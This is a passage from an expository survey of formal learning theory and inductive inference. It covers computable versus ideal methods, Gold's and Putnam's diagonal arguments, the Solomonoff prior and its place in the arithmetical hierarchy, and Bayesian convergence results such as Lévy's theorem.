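The last quantifier accounts for the difference between the two levels. Whether p ever produces an output depends on p, not on the signal, and an ideal method can have all such facts built in. A computable method has to run p, and while p is still running, it may be impossible for the method to determine whether p will ever stop. *Computational Epistemology*, a summary of research at Carnegie Mellon University, compares ordinary induction to sucking in an infinite noodle, and the halting problem to sucking on a sweet that fits in the mouth but never dissolves.

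A computable method cannot use the ideal method's list either, because no program can list all and only the total programs. Belot gives the standard proof in *Mechanical Turkeys* (2025). Given such a list, one could write a program that, on input n, outputs one more than the nth program on the list outputs on n. This program would be total, but it would differ from every program on the list.

In the computable version of Kelly's theorem, arithmetical levels replace Borel ones, so a computable method can verify a hypothesis in the limit exactly when the hypothesis is arithmetical Σ2. The astronomer's hypothesis is not, so no computable method can verify it in the limit. Suppose one could. Every finite record is the beginning of some uncomputable signal, on which the method must output something other than "true" infinitely often. So a program can start from any record, search through its extensions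 until the method outputs something other than "true", and then repeat the search from there. The signal it builds is computable, but the method never settles on "true" for that signal. This argument does not apply to the ideal method, because no program can carry out the search against it.

A computable method can still refute the hypothesis gradually. It runs all programs side by side and scores each by how many entries, counting from the first, it has correctly produced so far. At each stage, the method outputs 1/k, where k is the position in its list of the first program whose score has just risen, or 0 if no score has just risen. If the signal is uncomputable, each program's score rises only finitely often, so the outputs approach 0. If program k generates the signal, its score keeps rising, so the outputs are at least 1/k infinitely often. A more elaborate version of the search argument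 shows that no computable method can verify the hypothesis gradually.

### An irony for cognitive science

According to the textbook chapter *Identification by Computable Scientists*, one of the most popular hypotheses in cognitive science is that a computer can simulate human reasoning. In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, Kelly imagines psychologists who record a person's behaviour as a data stream and investigate whether it is computable. He points out the irony that if the hypothesis is true of everyone, the psychologists are computable methods themselves and cannot verify it in the limit. An inquirer who could follow the ideal method would be a counterexample to the hypothesis.

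The irony concerns methods that are guaranteed to succeed. A psychologist who always answers "computable" is right if the behaviour is computable but wrong if it is not, and so has no such guarantee. The argument also idealizes people, since a real person produces only a finite record, and every finite record has some program that reproduces it.

### Assumptions that only an ideal method can use

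Background assumptions can widen the gap between ideal and computable methods. Terwijn (2002), in *Learning and Computing in the Limit*, proves that under any background assumptions, a computable method decides a question in the limit exactly when some arithmetical Δ2 hypothesis agrees with it on all the possible streams. He then gives a case where an ideal method succeeds although no such hypothesis exists.

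The observations in this case are 0s and 1s, and the question is whether 1 appears infinitely often. We give each arithmetical Σ2 hypothesis a code number n. For each n, we choose one stream whose first 1 is in position n and on which hypothesis n gives the wrong answer. Such a stream exists because "1 appears infinitely often" is not Σ2, even among streams whose first 1 is in position n. The background assumption is that the data stream is one of those chosen.

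An ideal method can decide the question with certainty by waiting for the first 1, whose position identifies the stream, and then looking up the answer. A computable method cannot decide the question even in the limit. If it could, some Σ2 hypothesis would give the right answer on every possible stream, but the stream that carries that hypothesis's code is a counterexample. The same argument cannot rule out every ideal method, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably many code numbers.

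### Finding the program

Now suppose the astronomer knows that the signal is computable and wants a program that generates it. An ideal method can identify one in the limit by always conjecturing the first total program on the list that fits the data so far. Gold proved that no computable method can identify a program in the limit for every computable signal.

The proof is a diagonal construction. Given a computable learner, a program builds a signal as follows:

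1. Add zeros, running the learner's conjectures for longer and longer, until one of them outputs 0 for the entry after the data it was based on.
2. Make that entry 1.
3. Go back to step 1.

If the learner identifies every computable signal, step 1 always ends, because continuing the signal with zeros forever would make it computable, and the learner would have to settle on a program that predicts those zeros. The construction therefore produces a computable signal. But infinitely many of the learner's conjectures predict 0 where the signal has 1, so the learner never settles on a correct program.

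*Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability* (Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues) describes two classes of signals. Some computable learner can identify each class, but no single computable learner can identify both. The first class contains the signals that are zero from some point on. A learner can conjecture a program that repeats the data so far and then outputs zeros. The second contains the signals in which a fixed entry, such as the 17th, is the code of a program that generates the whole signal. A learner only has to wait for that entry and output it.

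A variant of the diagonal construction shows that no computable learner can learn the combined class. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can have access to its own code, so the program that builds the signal can put its code in the 17th entry. It then follows the three steps. If step 1 always ends, the signal belongs to the second class and the learner fails on it. If step 1 at some point runs forever, the learner fails on the signal that continues with zeros, which belongs to the first class. An ideal learner can learn the combined class because the class is countable.

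A single computable learner can succeed on every computable signal if the standard of success is weak enough. Leo Harrington proved that some computable learner, on any computable signal, eventually makes only conjectures with finitely many errors each. The conjectures may keep changing, and the number of errors in each has no bound, so the learner might keep mispredicting the next entry.

### How much help a program needs

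We can also measure the difficulty by what extra information would remove it. An *oracle* is an infinite table of facts that a program may consult, none of them specific to the signal.

Gold's procedure lets a learner with an oracle for the halting problem eventually settle on a correct program for any computable data stream. The learner conjectures the first program in a list that produces every entry observed so far, and uses the oracle to avoid waiting for programs that never halt. Each program listed before the first correct one gives a wrong entry or no output for some n, and the learner eventually detects this.

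Adleman and Blum (1991) showed in *Inductive inference and unsolvability* that an oracle allows a program to identify every computable signal if and only if it allows a program to decide in the limit whether any given program is total. Computability theorists call such oracles *high*. Some high oracles are too weak to solve the halting problem.

A high oracle suffices because the learner can conjecture the first program that currently looks total and has not yet produced a wrong entry. Of the programs listed before the first correct one, the non-total ones eventually stop looking total, and the total ones eventually produce a wrong entry. The proof that nothing weaker suffices is much harder.

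Adleman and Blum also show that the same amount of help is needed to decide in the limit whether a computable stream has infinitely many nonzero entries. This is the swan question restricted to computable streams. There are only countably many such streams, so an ideal method can answer by identifying the stream. A computable method cannot answer the question, because the demon that shows a black swan whenever the method outputs "finitely many" can itself be a program, which makes its stream computable.

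The number of questions that a learner may ask also matters. Fortnow and colleagues compare several cases:

| Standard of success | Questions allowed for each signal | Oracles that suffice for all computable signals |
|---|---|---|
| Settle on one right program | Any number | Exactly the high ones |
| Settle on one right program | Finitely many | Exactly those that, combined with the halting problem, settle whether a program is total |
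| Settle on one right program | At most m, for a fixed m | None |
| Behaviourally correct learning | Any number | Include some that are not high |

An oracle for the halting problem does not help a learner that can ask it only finitely many questions. A program without the oracle can guess the answers in the limit, and its guesses about any finite set of questions are eventually all correct. Gold's procedure avoids this limitation because it never stops consulting the oracle, even after it has found the right program.

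### Testing a theory without deriving its predictions

Kelly and Schulte show that a program does not always need to be able to derive a theory's predictions in order to test it. A natural way to test a theory is to derive its next prediction, compare this with the next observation, and reject the theory if they differ. A program that derives a wrong prediction may then reject a true theory or keep a false one, and a program that can't derive a prediction seems able only to guess.

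In one example, the first observation is the code of a program p. The theory is that if the observation in position p is some number k other than 0, then p halts within k steps. The data provide the time limit k, so a program can decide with certainty whether the theory is true by waiting for k and running p for k steps. But once p is known, the theory predicts a 0 in position p exactly when p never halts, and no program can derive all such predictions.

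That theory makes predictions only in some cases, whereas Kelly and Schulte's main example, the refutable theory about the truth of arithmetical sentences, fixes every observation in advance.

Its starting point is a result of Hilbert and Bernays about a simpler stream, which has a 1 for each true sentence and a 0 for each false one. No formula in the arithmetical hierarchy defines the entries of this stream one by one. But a Π2 condition picks out the stream as a whole, because the truth of a complex sentence depends on the truth of simpler ones. For example, a sentence of the form "there is a number such that..." must have the entry 1 exactly when at least one of its instances does.

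Half of this last requirement is hard to check. If a "there is" sentence has the entry 1, a program may search forever for an instance that also has the entry 1, so it can refute the hypothesis only in the limit. If the least example is added to each entry, the program can check that instance directly instead of searching. This lowers the condition from Π2 to Π1, so the program can refute the hypothesis with certainty.

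The least example can be any number, so the entries now take infinitely many values. This is essential, because if only finitely many values were possible, a program could compute the predictions of any theory that fixes every observation and that a program can refute with certainty. To compute the nth prediction, it would list all possible records of length n, then n + 1 and so on, and discard those on which the refuting program rejects the theory. At some length, all the remaining records would have the same nth entry, which is the prediction.

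If the surviving records never agreed on the nth entry, arbitrarily long ones would have a wrong nth entry. By Kőnig's lemma, an infinite tree has an infinite path if each node has finitely many children, so these records would include all the beginnings of a single infinite stream. The refuting program would never reject the theory on that stream, although the theory is false there.

If entries can take infinitely many values, a program cannot list all records of a given length, and Kőnig's lemma no longer applies. A stream can contain an enormous number as the supposed example for a false "there is" sentence, and the error may not show until the stream reaches that instance. There are always larger numbers, so for any given length, some wrong records of that length show no error.

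For theories that fix every observation, Kelly and Schulte's results are as follows:

| What a program can do with the theory | Finitely many possible values | Infinitely many possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Refute it with certainty | A program can compute the predictions | The predictions may be outside the arithmetical hierarchy |
| Verify it in the limit | A program can compute the predictions | The predictions may be outside the arithmetical hierarchy |
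| Refute it in the limit | The predictions may be outside the arithmetical hierarchy | The predictions may be outside the arithmetical hierarchy |

The table also shows why some theories are harder to test than their predictions are to compute. Consider the theory that the data stream lists, for each program in turn, a 1 if it halts and a 0 if it does not. These predictions can be computed in the limit by guessing 0 for each listed program and switching to 1 if it halts. But no program can verify the theory in the limit, let alone refute it with certainty. If one could, the predictions would be computable, which they are not, because each observation has only two possible values. An ideal method can test the theory by comparing each observation with the right answer.

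Kelly and Schulte constructed their main example to have this property, and they left open whether any theory of real scientific interest has it.

### Norms that harm computable learners

Many accounts of rational inquiry include the rule never to keep a conjecture that the data contradict. Learning theorists call a learner that obeys this rule *consistent*. An ideal learner can obey the rule and still identify all computable signals, since identification by enumeration is consistent, but the rule can make an easy problem unsolvable for computable learners.

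Lenore and Manuel Blum gave an example with only two languages, the set of codes of programs that halt and the set of all numbers. The learner receives a text for one of them. A computable learner can use one program that is known never to halt, conjecturing the halting set until that program's code appears and the set of all numbers afterwards. It always settles on the right language, but it may keep conjecturing the halting set after the codes of other programs that never halt have appeared.

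No consistent computable learner can identify both languages. If one did, it would have a locking sequence for the halting set, a finite sequence after which further members of the set never change the learner's conjecture. To find out whether program x halts, one could show the learner this sequence followed by x. If x halts, the conjecture stays the same. If x does not halt, x contradicts the conjecture, so a consistent learner has to change it. This test would therefore solve the halting problem.

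Kelly and Schulte's program for testing the theory of arithmetical truth must also be inconsistent, because it often has to wait for later entries before it can check an earlier one. No finite amount of extra computing time would remove every such delay. Kelly and Schulte suggest that the program needs future observations to settle whether the theory is compatible with the data so far, even though this looks like a purely logical question.

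This is a problem for Bayesians, whose standard rule for updating gives a hypothesis probability 0 as soon as the data contradict it. Kelly and Schulte prove that no arithmetically definable Bayesian method has probabilities that approach 1 whenever this theory is true and 0 whenever it is false. The probabilities of such a method would provide an arithmetical definition of the correct stream, and no such definition exists. Similarly, a consistent program's verdicts would let another program compute the stream. An ordinary program that is allowed to respond late can therefore refute a theory that much more powerful Bayesian methods cannot reliably assess. A Bayesian can reply, as in the swan problem, that these failures have prior probability 0.

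Another common rule is to keep a conjecture until the data contradict it. Angluin found a class of languages that no computable learner can learn while following this rule. For each number e, the class contains the infinite language {e, e + 1, e + 2, ...}. If program e halts, but only after more than d steps, the class also contains the finite language that runs from e to e + d.

A computable learner can let e be the smallest number seen so far and conjecture the infinite language while program e is running. If the program halts, only finitely many finite languages starting at e are possible. The learner then conjectures the one that ends at the largest number seen, or the infinite language if none does. But the learner may have to drop the infinite language even though no sentence has contradicted it.

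Suppose that a computable learner never did this and still identified the class. For any e, a program could show it e, e + 1, e + 2 and so on until it conjectured a language that contains all the numbers shown so far and at least one larger number. Let e + d be the last number shown. If program e halted after more than d steps, the language {e, ..., e + d} would be in the class, and on a text for that language the learner would be stuck with a conjecture that is too large. So program e either halts within d steps or never halts. Running it for d steps would determine which, so the halting problem would be solvable.

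Belot reports similar results for learners that see the values of a computable function. Rolf Wiehagen showed in 1976 that computable learners required to be consistent cannot identify some otherwise identifiable classes of functions. Peter Kugel showed in 1977 that they can identify even fewer classes if they must also keep each conjecture until the data contradict it.

Identification by enumeration, which obeys both rules, is also restrictive. Juhl pointed out in 1993 that Bayesian learning is essentially a form of it in this setting, with hypotheses ordered by prior probability. A computable learner cannot use enumeration to identify the class of functions whose first value is the code of a program that computes them. It would need a program that lists only total functions and includes the whole class. But given any program that lists total functions, one can write another that outputs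 its own code as the first value and then differs from the first function on the list at the second value, from the second function at the third value, and so on. The new program computes a function in the class that is missing from the list. A learner that uses no list can identify the whole class by outputting the first value it sees as its hypothesis.

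## Predicting the next symbol of a computable sequence

An astronomer who knows that a signal is computable may not need the program that generates it, because it could be enough to predict each entry from the earlier ones. Suppose every entry is 0 or 1. A *predictor* is a rule that takes any finite beginning of the signal and gives a probability for each possible next bit. It succeeds on a signal if the probability it gives to the actual next bit tends to 1.

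In 1963 Putnam proved that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. A year later, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method that does succeed on all of them but is not computable.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Carnap wanted an inductive logic that would determine how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took the goal to be a "universal learning machine" and argued that no such machine is possible. It would have to detect every computable pattern eventually, and it would have to be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could use it.

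For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence on which the predictor fails. The program runs the predictor on the bits so far, then adds a 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least one half, and a 1 otherwise. The predictor fails because it never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Yet the sequence is computable, so a second predictor that runs the same program can predict every bit with certainty.

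For example, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule gives 1 a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits, of which s were 1s. Before any data this is 1/2, so the program adds a 0. The probability of 1 is then 1/3, so it adds a 1. The probability returns to 1/2, and the program adds another 0. The resulting sequence is 010101..., and Laplace's rule never predicts it better than a coin toss.

Putnam's own version assumes less than computability. It requires only that, for any computable pattern, one can calculate how many more confirming cases would raise the probability of the next one above one half. This is enough to build a sequence that repeatedly follows a pattern until that probability exceeds one half and then breaks the pattern.

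Carnap replied that his published methods ignore the order of the observations, so the difficulty did not arise for them. For a future system that used the order, he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which each bit depends on a fixed number of bits just before it. This restriction excludes Putnam's example, a law that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap thought that no physicist would take such a law seriously, while Putnam held that existing inductive methods could establish it. In learning theory, Carnap's restriction is a background assumption, and it makes the problem solvable because any sequence that a law of finite span completely determines ends up repeating a fixed block forever, and a program can list all such sequences.

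### Hypotheses from outside

Putnam thought scientists escape the argument because they propose theories. His preferred method takes the hypotheses people propose over time and predicts with the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method eventually adopts it permanently.

Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour objected in 1994 that this success depends on the supply of hypotheses. As Sterkenburg explains, no program can supply every computable hypothesis, for the same reason that no program can list exactly the total programs. If Putnam's method may use an uncomputable supply, Carnap's methods should be allowed to use one too.

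Kelly and his coauthors defended Putnam's proposal by treating it as an *architecture*, a recipe for building methods. For every computable sequence, some computable method built to the recipe succeeds, although no single method succeeds on all of them. Sterkenburg answers that Bayesians have such an architecture too. They choose a list of hypotheses, give each a positive weight, and predict with the weighted average, which succeeds whenever the true hypothesis is on the list. So Putnam's argument gives no reason to prefer his method to a Bayesian one.

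A Bayesian can also add hypotheses as people propose them. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, shows that several versions of this approach, due to Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, may fail to converge to the truth even after someone has proposed it. This can happen when new hypotheses keep arriving, each tailored to the data so far. The remedy is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the Bayesian did, so that it can gain weight only from later successes.

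### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff's idea was to include every pattern that a program can generate. His definition uses a universal machine U, which can run any program. U reads its program one bit at a time and writes output bits that it cannot erase. The *Solomonoff prior* M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with the finite sequence x when a fair coin toss determines each bit that U reads.

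Coin tosses produce a given k-bit program with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so M(x) is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all programs that make U produce output beginning with x. The sum leaves out any program with a shorter initial segment that already does this, because including it would count the same coin tosses twice. A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth.

The predicted probability that x continues with a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. After 0101010101, a 0 has the higher predicted probability of coming next, because on an ordinary machine the programs that alternate forever are shorter than those that alternate for ten symbols and then do something else.

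Some programs output x and then run forever without producing another bit. They contribute to M(x) but to neither M(x0) nor M(x1), so those two numbers add up to less than M(x). Mathematicians call such a function a *semimeasure*. Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970 by using semimeasures instead of ordinary probabilities.

### A bound on the total error

Suppose some program of 100 bits generates the data. That program alone makes M(x) at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for every beginning x of the sequence, however long. But M(x) is also at most the product of the probabilities that M assigned to the successive bits of x. Each time M assigns the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, this product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times in the infinite sequence.

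The same inequality limits M's total error, which is the sum of 1 − p over all positions, where p is the probability M gave to the actual bit. The total is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, because 1 − p is never more than −ln p.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a more general bound for weighted averages of predictors. A predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. On every sequence, the average's total loss exceeds that of any predictor included in it by at most −log₂ of that predictor's weight. For a predictor with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess is therefore at most 100 bits, no matter how long the sequence is.

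Solomonoff's 1978 theorem also covers random data, as long as a program can compute the true probabilities. It bounds the squared difference between M's probability that the next symbol is 1 and the true probability, summed over infinitely many predictions. If the true process has weight 2⁻ᵏ in M, the expected sum is at most k × (ln 2)/2, which is about 35 for k = 100.

These bounds limit how many errors occur but not when. Suppose a sequence is 0 while some program runs and 1 from the step when it halts. This sequence is only slightly more complex than the program. After a long run of 0s, M predicts another 0 with near certainty, and it is wrong when the program halts. No computable function of a program's length limits how late it can halt. An inquirer also cannot work out how many errors remain, because no program can compute the length of the shortest program for a given sequence.

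Advocates often present M as a justification of Ockham's razor, since it gives shorter programs more weight. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains M's success. One can define exactly the same family of Solomonoff priors with a suitably biased coin instead of a fair one, and the weights then no longer correspond to program lengths in the usual way. The proof that M succeeds requires only that every computable hypothesis have positive weight. In the swan example with four answers, by contrast, learning theorists can prove that preferring any answer but the simplest risks an extra mind change.

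### Putnam's construction against M

Putnam's construction also applies to M. It yields a sequence z in which each bit is 0 if M, given the earlier bits, assigns 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. M never assigns the next bit of z a probability above one half, so M(z₁...zₜ) is at most 2⁻ᵗ.

If M were computable, z would be computable too, and some program of k bits would generate it. Then M(z₁...zₜ) would be at least 2⁻ᵏ for every t, which is impossible once t is greater than k. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this argument to prove that M is not computable. Putnam's argument fails against M only because no program can construct z. M still fails on z, but z is not one of the sequences on which Solomonoff promised success.

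The sequence z can be limit computable, which is only slightly weaker than being computable. With an oracle for the halting problem, a program can calculate M's predictions to any desired accuracy. It can therefore keep choosing a next bit to which M gives a probability below, say, 0.6, and M fails on the resulting sequence.

### How uncomputable M is

Leike and Hutter locate M and related functions in the arithmetical hierarchy. A real-valued function f has the same level as the set of pairs (x, q), where q is a rational number, for which f(x) > q.

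| Version of M | Probability of a finite sequence | Probability of what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ1 | Δ2 |
| M, rescaled so that the probabilities add up | Δ2 | Δ2 |
| M without programs whose output is finite | Π2 | Δ3 |
| The same, rescaled | Δ3 | Δ3 |

The first entry follows from a short formula. Let φ(x, k) be the total weight of the programs that have output x by stage k when all programs run in parallel. As k grows, φ(x, k) never decreases, and it converges to M(x). So M(x) > q exactly when there is a k such that φ(x, k) > q. A program can check this inequality for any given k, which makes M arithmetical Σ1. One can therefore compute better and better lower bounds on M(x), but without ever knowing how far below M(x) they are.

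A prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, M(x1)/M(x). Improving the estimate of the numerator raises the ratio, and improving the estimate of the denominator lowers it. The estimates of the ratio may therefore rise and fall, but they still converge, so the prediction is limit computable.

No program can approximate M's predictions from below. Sterkenburg's proof assumes that such a program exists and uses it to build a sequence. The sequence continues with 1s until the program's estimate of M's probability for another 1 exceeds one half, then has a 0, and the process repeats. Each run of 1s ends, because otherwise the 1s would continue forever and M would learn to predict them. The resulting sequence is computable, but M's predictions never converge on it, which is impossible for a computable sequence.

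The third row removes the programs that stop producing output, which are the reason why M's probabilities do not add up. A program keeps its place only if, for every n, there is a stage at which it outputs an nth bit. This extra "for every" raises the level. The remaining weight for x is at least q exactly when, for every n and every margin, there is a stage at which programs that have output x and n further bits have a total weight within that margin of q or above it. That is a Π2 condition. (Leike and Hutter's formula has "more than q", which can fail if the weight is exactly q.)

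Leike and Hutter prove that the levels in the last two rows cannot be lowered in general, but their proof covers only specially designed universal machines. Each machine has a series of added programs, and the nth program produces infinite output exactly when the answer to the nth case of some hard Π2 question is yes. Anyone who could compute the remaining weights in the limit could then answer that question in the limit.

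### Universal for a class, outside the class

Putnam's construction works for any class of predictors defined by what a program can do with a given oracle. Any predictor in the class can be used to build a sequence that it fails on but that another predictor in the class predicts perfectly. Sterkenburg concludes that no level of the arithmetical hierarchy contains a universal predictor for that level.

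M seems to be an exception, since it is a Σ1 semimeasure and is at least as large as every other Σ1 semimeasure, up to a constant factor. It can exist for the same reason a universal program can, because the diagonal argument against a list of total programs fails if the listed programs may give no output. However, a predictor has to output the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which is not Σ1. Sterkenburg argues that the exception disappears once we compare predictors instead of semimeasures.

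The pattern also appears far below M, among the primitive recursive predictors, in which the number of times each loop runs is fixed before the loop starts. A program can list all of these predictors. The predictor in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) adds them one at a time and gives more weight to those with fewer errors. On every binary sequence, its average error per bit is eventually at most that of any given primitive recursive predictor plus an arbitrarily small margin. The combined predictor is computable, but no primitive recursive predictor could achieve this guarantee.

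Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive recursive predictor is wrong half the time in the long run, while a combined predictor with a suitably ordered list has an error rate that tends to zero. One can repeat the process with larger classes, such as the predictors that can be proved from a fixed set of axioms to always halt. Each class has a computable universal predictor outside it.

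Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir found a similar trade-off in 1982 for probabilities of sentences. Their language contains arithmetic as well as empirical terms, so it can express claims such as "every swan in a prime-numbered position is white". *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) explains why a richer language needs a more complex prior. Gaifman and Snir's priors give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. If an arithmetical formula defined such a prior, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula does that. So these priors lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

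Gaifman and Snir's solution is to count a prior as definable if a formula defines its values for quantifier-free empirical sentences, such as "the third swan is white". Those values determine the prior's values for all other sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of having a rich language, which was to assign probabilities to complex hypotheses.

### Neth's dilemma

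Two common objections to Solomonoff's M are that it is not computable and that it depends on the choice of universal machine. On a suitably contrived machine, the shortest program that outputs ten 0s goes on to output 1s, so M predicts a 1 after ten 0s.

The usual reply to the first objection is *convergence*. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so two Solomonoff priors differ by at most a constant factor in each direction. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the priors' predictions converge as data accumulate, except on a set of sequences to which both priors give probability zero. The reply to the second is *approximation*. A program can approximate M by limiting the running time of the programs it considers, and raising the limit brings its results closer to M.

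In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that one cannot give both replies. A usable approximation is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. A different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The convergence theorem does not apply to two such predictors, and they may disagree forever.

Neth's example starts with a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Putnam's construction, applied to this predictor, produces the sequence of all 0s. A second predictor gives that sequence a probability of one half at the start and otherwise treats the bits as coin tosses. After twenty 0s, the second predictor gives another 0 a probability close to 1, while the first still gives it one half, as it would after any number of 0s. Both count as approximations to a Solomonoff prior because, as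 Sterkenburg notes, one can design a universal machine whose time-limited version of M matches any given computable predictor.

If we accepted only approximations that agree on which sequences are possible, they would all rule out some computable sequence in advance, whereas M was meant to rule out none.

Another response is that a person's real probabilities are those of M, and the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that anyone can have an uncomputable prior, since it seems that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one. Neth adds that the dilemma does not trouble subjective Bayesians, who never expected a prior to be free of substantive assumptions.

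### One standard or a method for each problem

Kelly and his colleagues first state the problem, including the background assumptions, the sense of success and whether the method must be computable, and then look for the best method for that problem rather than a universal one. If the signal is known to be primitive recursive, a program can predict it in the limit by working through a list of the primitive recursive functions. If it is known only to be computable, no single program can do this for every possible signal, and it is then useful to ask which further assumption or oracle would make the problem solvable.

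Solomonoff's followers want a single standard for all problems. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his probabilities could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction systems. An inquirer often does not know which background assumptions are safe, and M requires only that some program generate the data or its probabilities. M's error bound depends on the complexity of that program. Leike and Hutter accept that the standard is uncomputable but require it to be at least limit computable, so that an ordinary program can approach it. M's predictions are limit computable, but those of the version without finite outputs are not.

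Mercier and colleagues think that limit computability is too weak to be useful, because no one knows at any finite stage how close an estimate is. Learning theorists can hardly object on that ground alone, since they recommend methods that settle on the truth without anyone knowing when. However, a predictor based on M depends on two limits at once, one in the data and one in the computation. Suppose a program calculates for a million steps before its first prediction, two million before its second, and so on. For any fixed data, longer calculation would bring its estimate as close to M as desired. But the program is a computable predictor, so it fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that any rule for when to stop calculating either makes the predictor no longer universal or is itself uncomputable.

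M gives little help in choosing between approximations, though an approximation may still be good at some problems and M's defenders can say that ideals in other fields are also out of reach. Sterkenburg gives an example from machine learning. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that are simple, as measured by a standard compression algorithm, and saw a similarity to Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg finds this bias interesting but thinks the comparison adds little, because the important question is which kinds of data suit this particular bias.

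Yet Kelly's approach does not supply a best program for predicting all computable sequences either. For any computable predictor, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which it fails. Schulte's way of improving a failing method turns that predictor into a second computable predictor that also succeeds on this sequence, but Putnam's construction then produces another sequence on which the second predictor fails.

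## A coin tossed forever: success with probability one

Bayesians can dismiss the streams on which their methods fail by giving them prior probability zero, as they could with the swans and with the theory of arithmetical truth. If such failures do not count, a learner can answer far more questions.

Suppose someone tosses a coin forever and asks whether heads will come up infinitely often. This is the swan question with heads in place of black swans, so no method decides it in the limit on every stream.

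A Bayesian might give probability 1/2 to the coin being fair forever and 1/2 to it being fair before toss N and landing tails on every toss from N on, where N is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. If the latest head in n tosses was toss L, the posterior odds on "only finitely many heads" are roughly 2ⁿ⁻²ᴸ to 1. The Bayesian therefore favours "finitely many" once the tails since the latest head outnumber all the tosses up to and including it.

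If heads stop, L stays fixed while n grows, and the credence in "finitely many" tends to 1. If a fair coin produces the tosses, such long runs of tails soon stop occurring, and that credence tends to 0. But suppose heads come up only at tosses 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The odds on "finitely many" are about 2⁷⁹ to 1 just before toss 100, and 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 against just after it. The credence swings back and forth forever, and the Bayesian never learns that there are infinitely many heads. However, this Bayesian assigns probability zero to the set of all streams that cause such a failure.

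### Lévy's theorem

Paul Lévy proved in 1937 that this holds in general. For any prior and any Borel hypothesis, the credence in the hypothesis tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of streams that has prior probability zero. The theorem also covers estimates of a quantity that depends on the whole stream, if its expected size is finite.

The proof starts with a hypothesis H, however complex, and a small positive number ε. There is a hypothesis C that a fixed number of tosses settles and that agrees with H except on a set D of probability less than ε².

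- After finitely many tosses, the credence in C is 0 or 1, and from then on the credence in H differs from it by at most the credence in D.
- The streams on which the credence in D ever exceeds ε have a total probability below ε. To see this, group them by the first record at which it does so. D takes up more than a share ε of each group, so if the groups had a total probability of ε or more, D would have a probability above ε².

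So with probability at least 1 − ε − ε², the credence in H ends up within ε of the truth. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the credence converges to the truth with probability one.

Rounding the credence to "true" or "false" gives an ideal method that decides H in the limit with probability one. The proof works for H at any level of the Borel hierarchy, so the hierarchy no longer separates the questions a learner can answer from those it cannot.

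The probability in the theorem comes from the Bayesian's own prior, and Zaffora Blando stresses in *Pride and Probability* that nothing outside that prior guarantees success. The theorem rules out a certain kind of doubt. As Brian Skyrms put it in 1984, Bayesians who ask why the actual stream should not be one of the exceptions already believe, with probability one, that it is not.

### How large is the set of failures?

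Kelly objected in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* that a set of failures can have probability zero and still be uncountable. In the example, a demon can make each gap between heads as long as it likes, so the Bayesian fails on uncountably many streams.

Kelly blamed *countable additivity*, the axiom that the probability of a countable union of incompatible events is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a Bayesian gives probability 1/2 to "no heads ever" and 1/2 to "at least one head". Countable additivity requires the probability of "at least one head" to equal the sum of the probabilities that the first head comes at toss 1, at toss 2 and so on. The probability that the first head comes after toss n must then approach 0 as n grows, so the credence in "no heads ever" approaches 1 as the run of tails continues.

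Without the axiom, each of these possibilities could have probability zero although their union has probability 1/2. No run of tails would then raise the credence in "no heads ever" above 1/2. The Bayesian would never learn the truth on the all-tails stream, which has probability 1/2. So the convergence theorem depends on an axiom that already makes late surprises improbable.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) uses topology to judge the size of the failure set, without relying on a prior. A set of streams is *nowhere dense* if every finite record has an extension that rules the set out. It is *meagre* if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and the complement of a meagre set is topologically *typical*.

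Belot calls a prior open-minded about a hypothesis if every finite record has one extension after which the credence is at least 1/2 and another after which it is below 1/2. The Bayesian in the example is open-minded about "finitely many heads", because enough tails raise the credence above 1/2 and a single head lowers it again.

For an open-minded prior, failure is typical. For each k, the streams on which the credence is at least 1/2 at some stage after toss k form an open set. Every finite record has an extension that guarantees membership, so the set's complement is nowhere dense. The same is true of the streams on which the credence falls below 1/2 at some stage after toss k. The union of all these complements, over every k, is meagre. On every stream outside that union, the credence is at least 1/2 infinitely often and below 1/2 infinitely often, so it cannot converge to 0 or 1.

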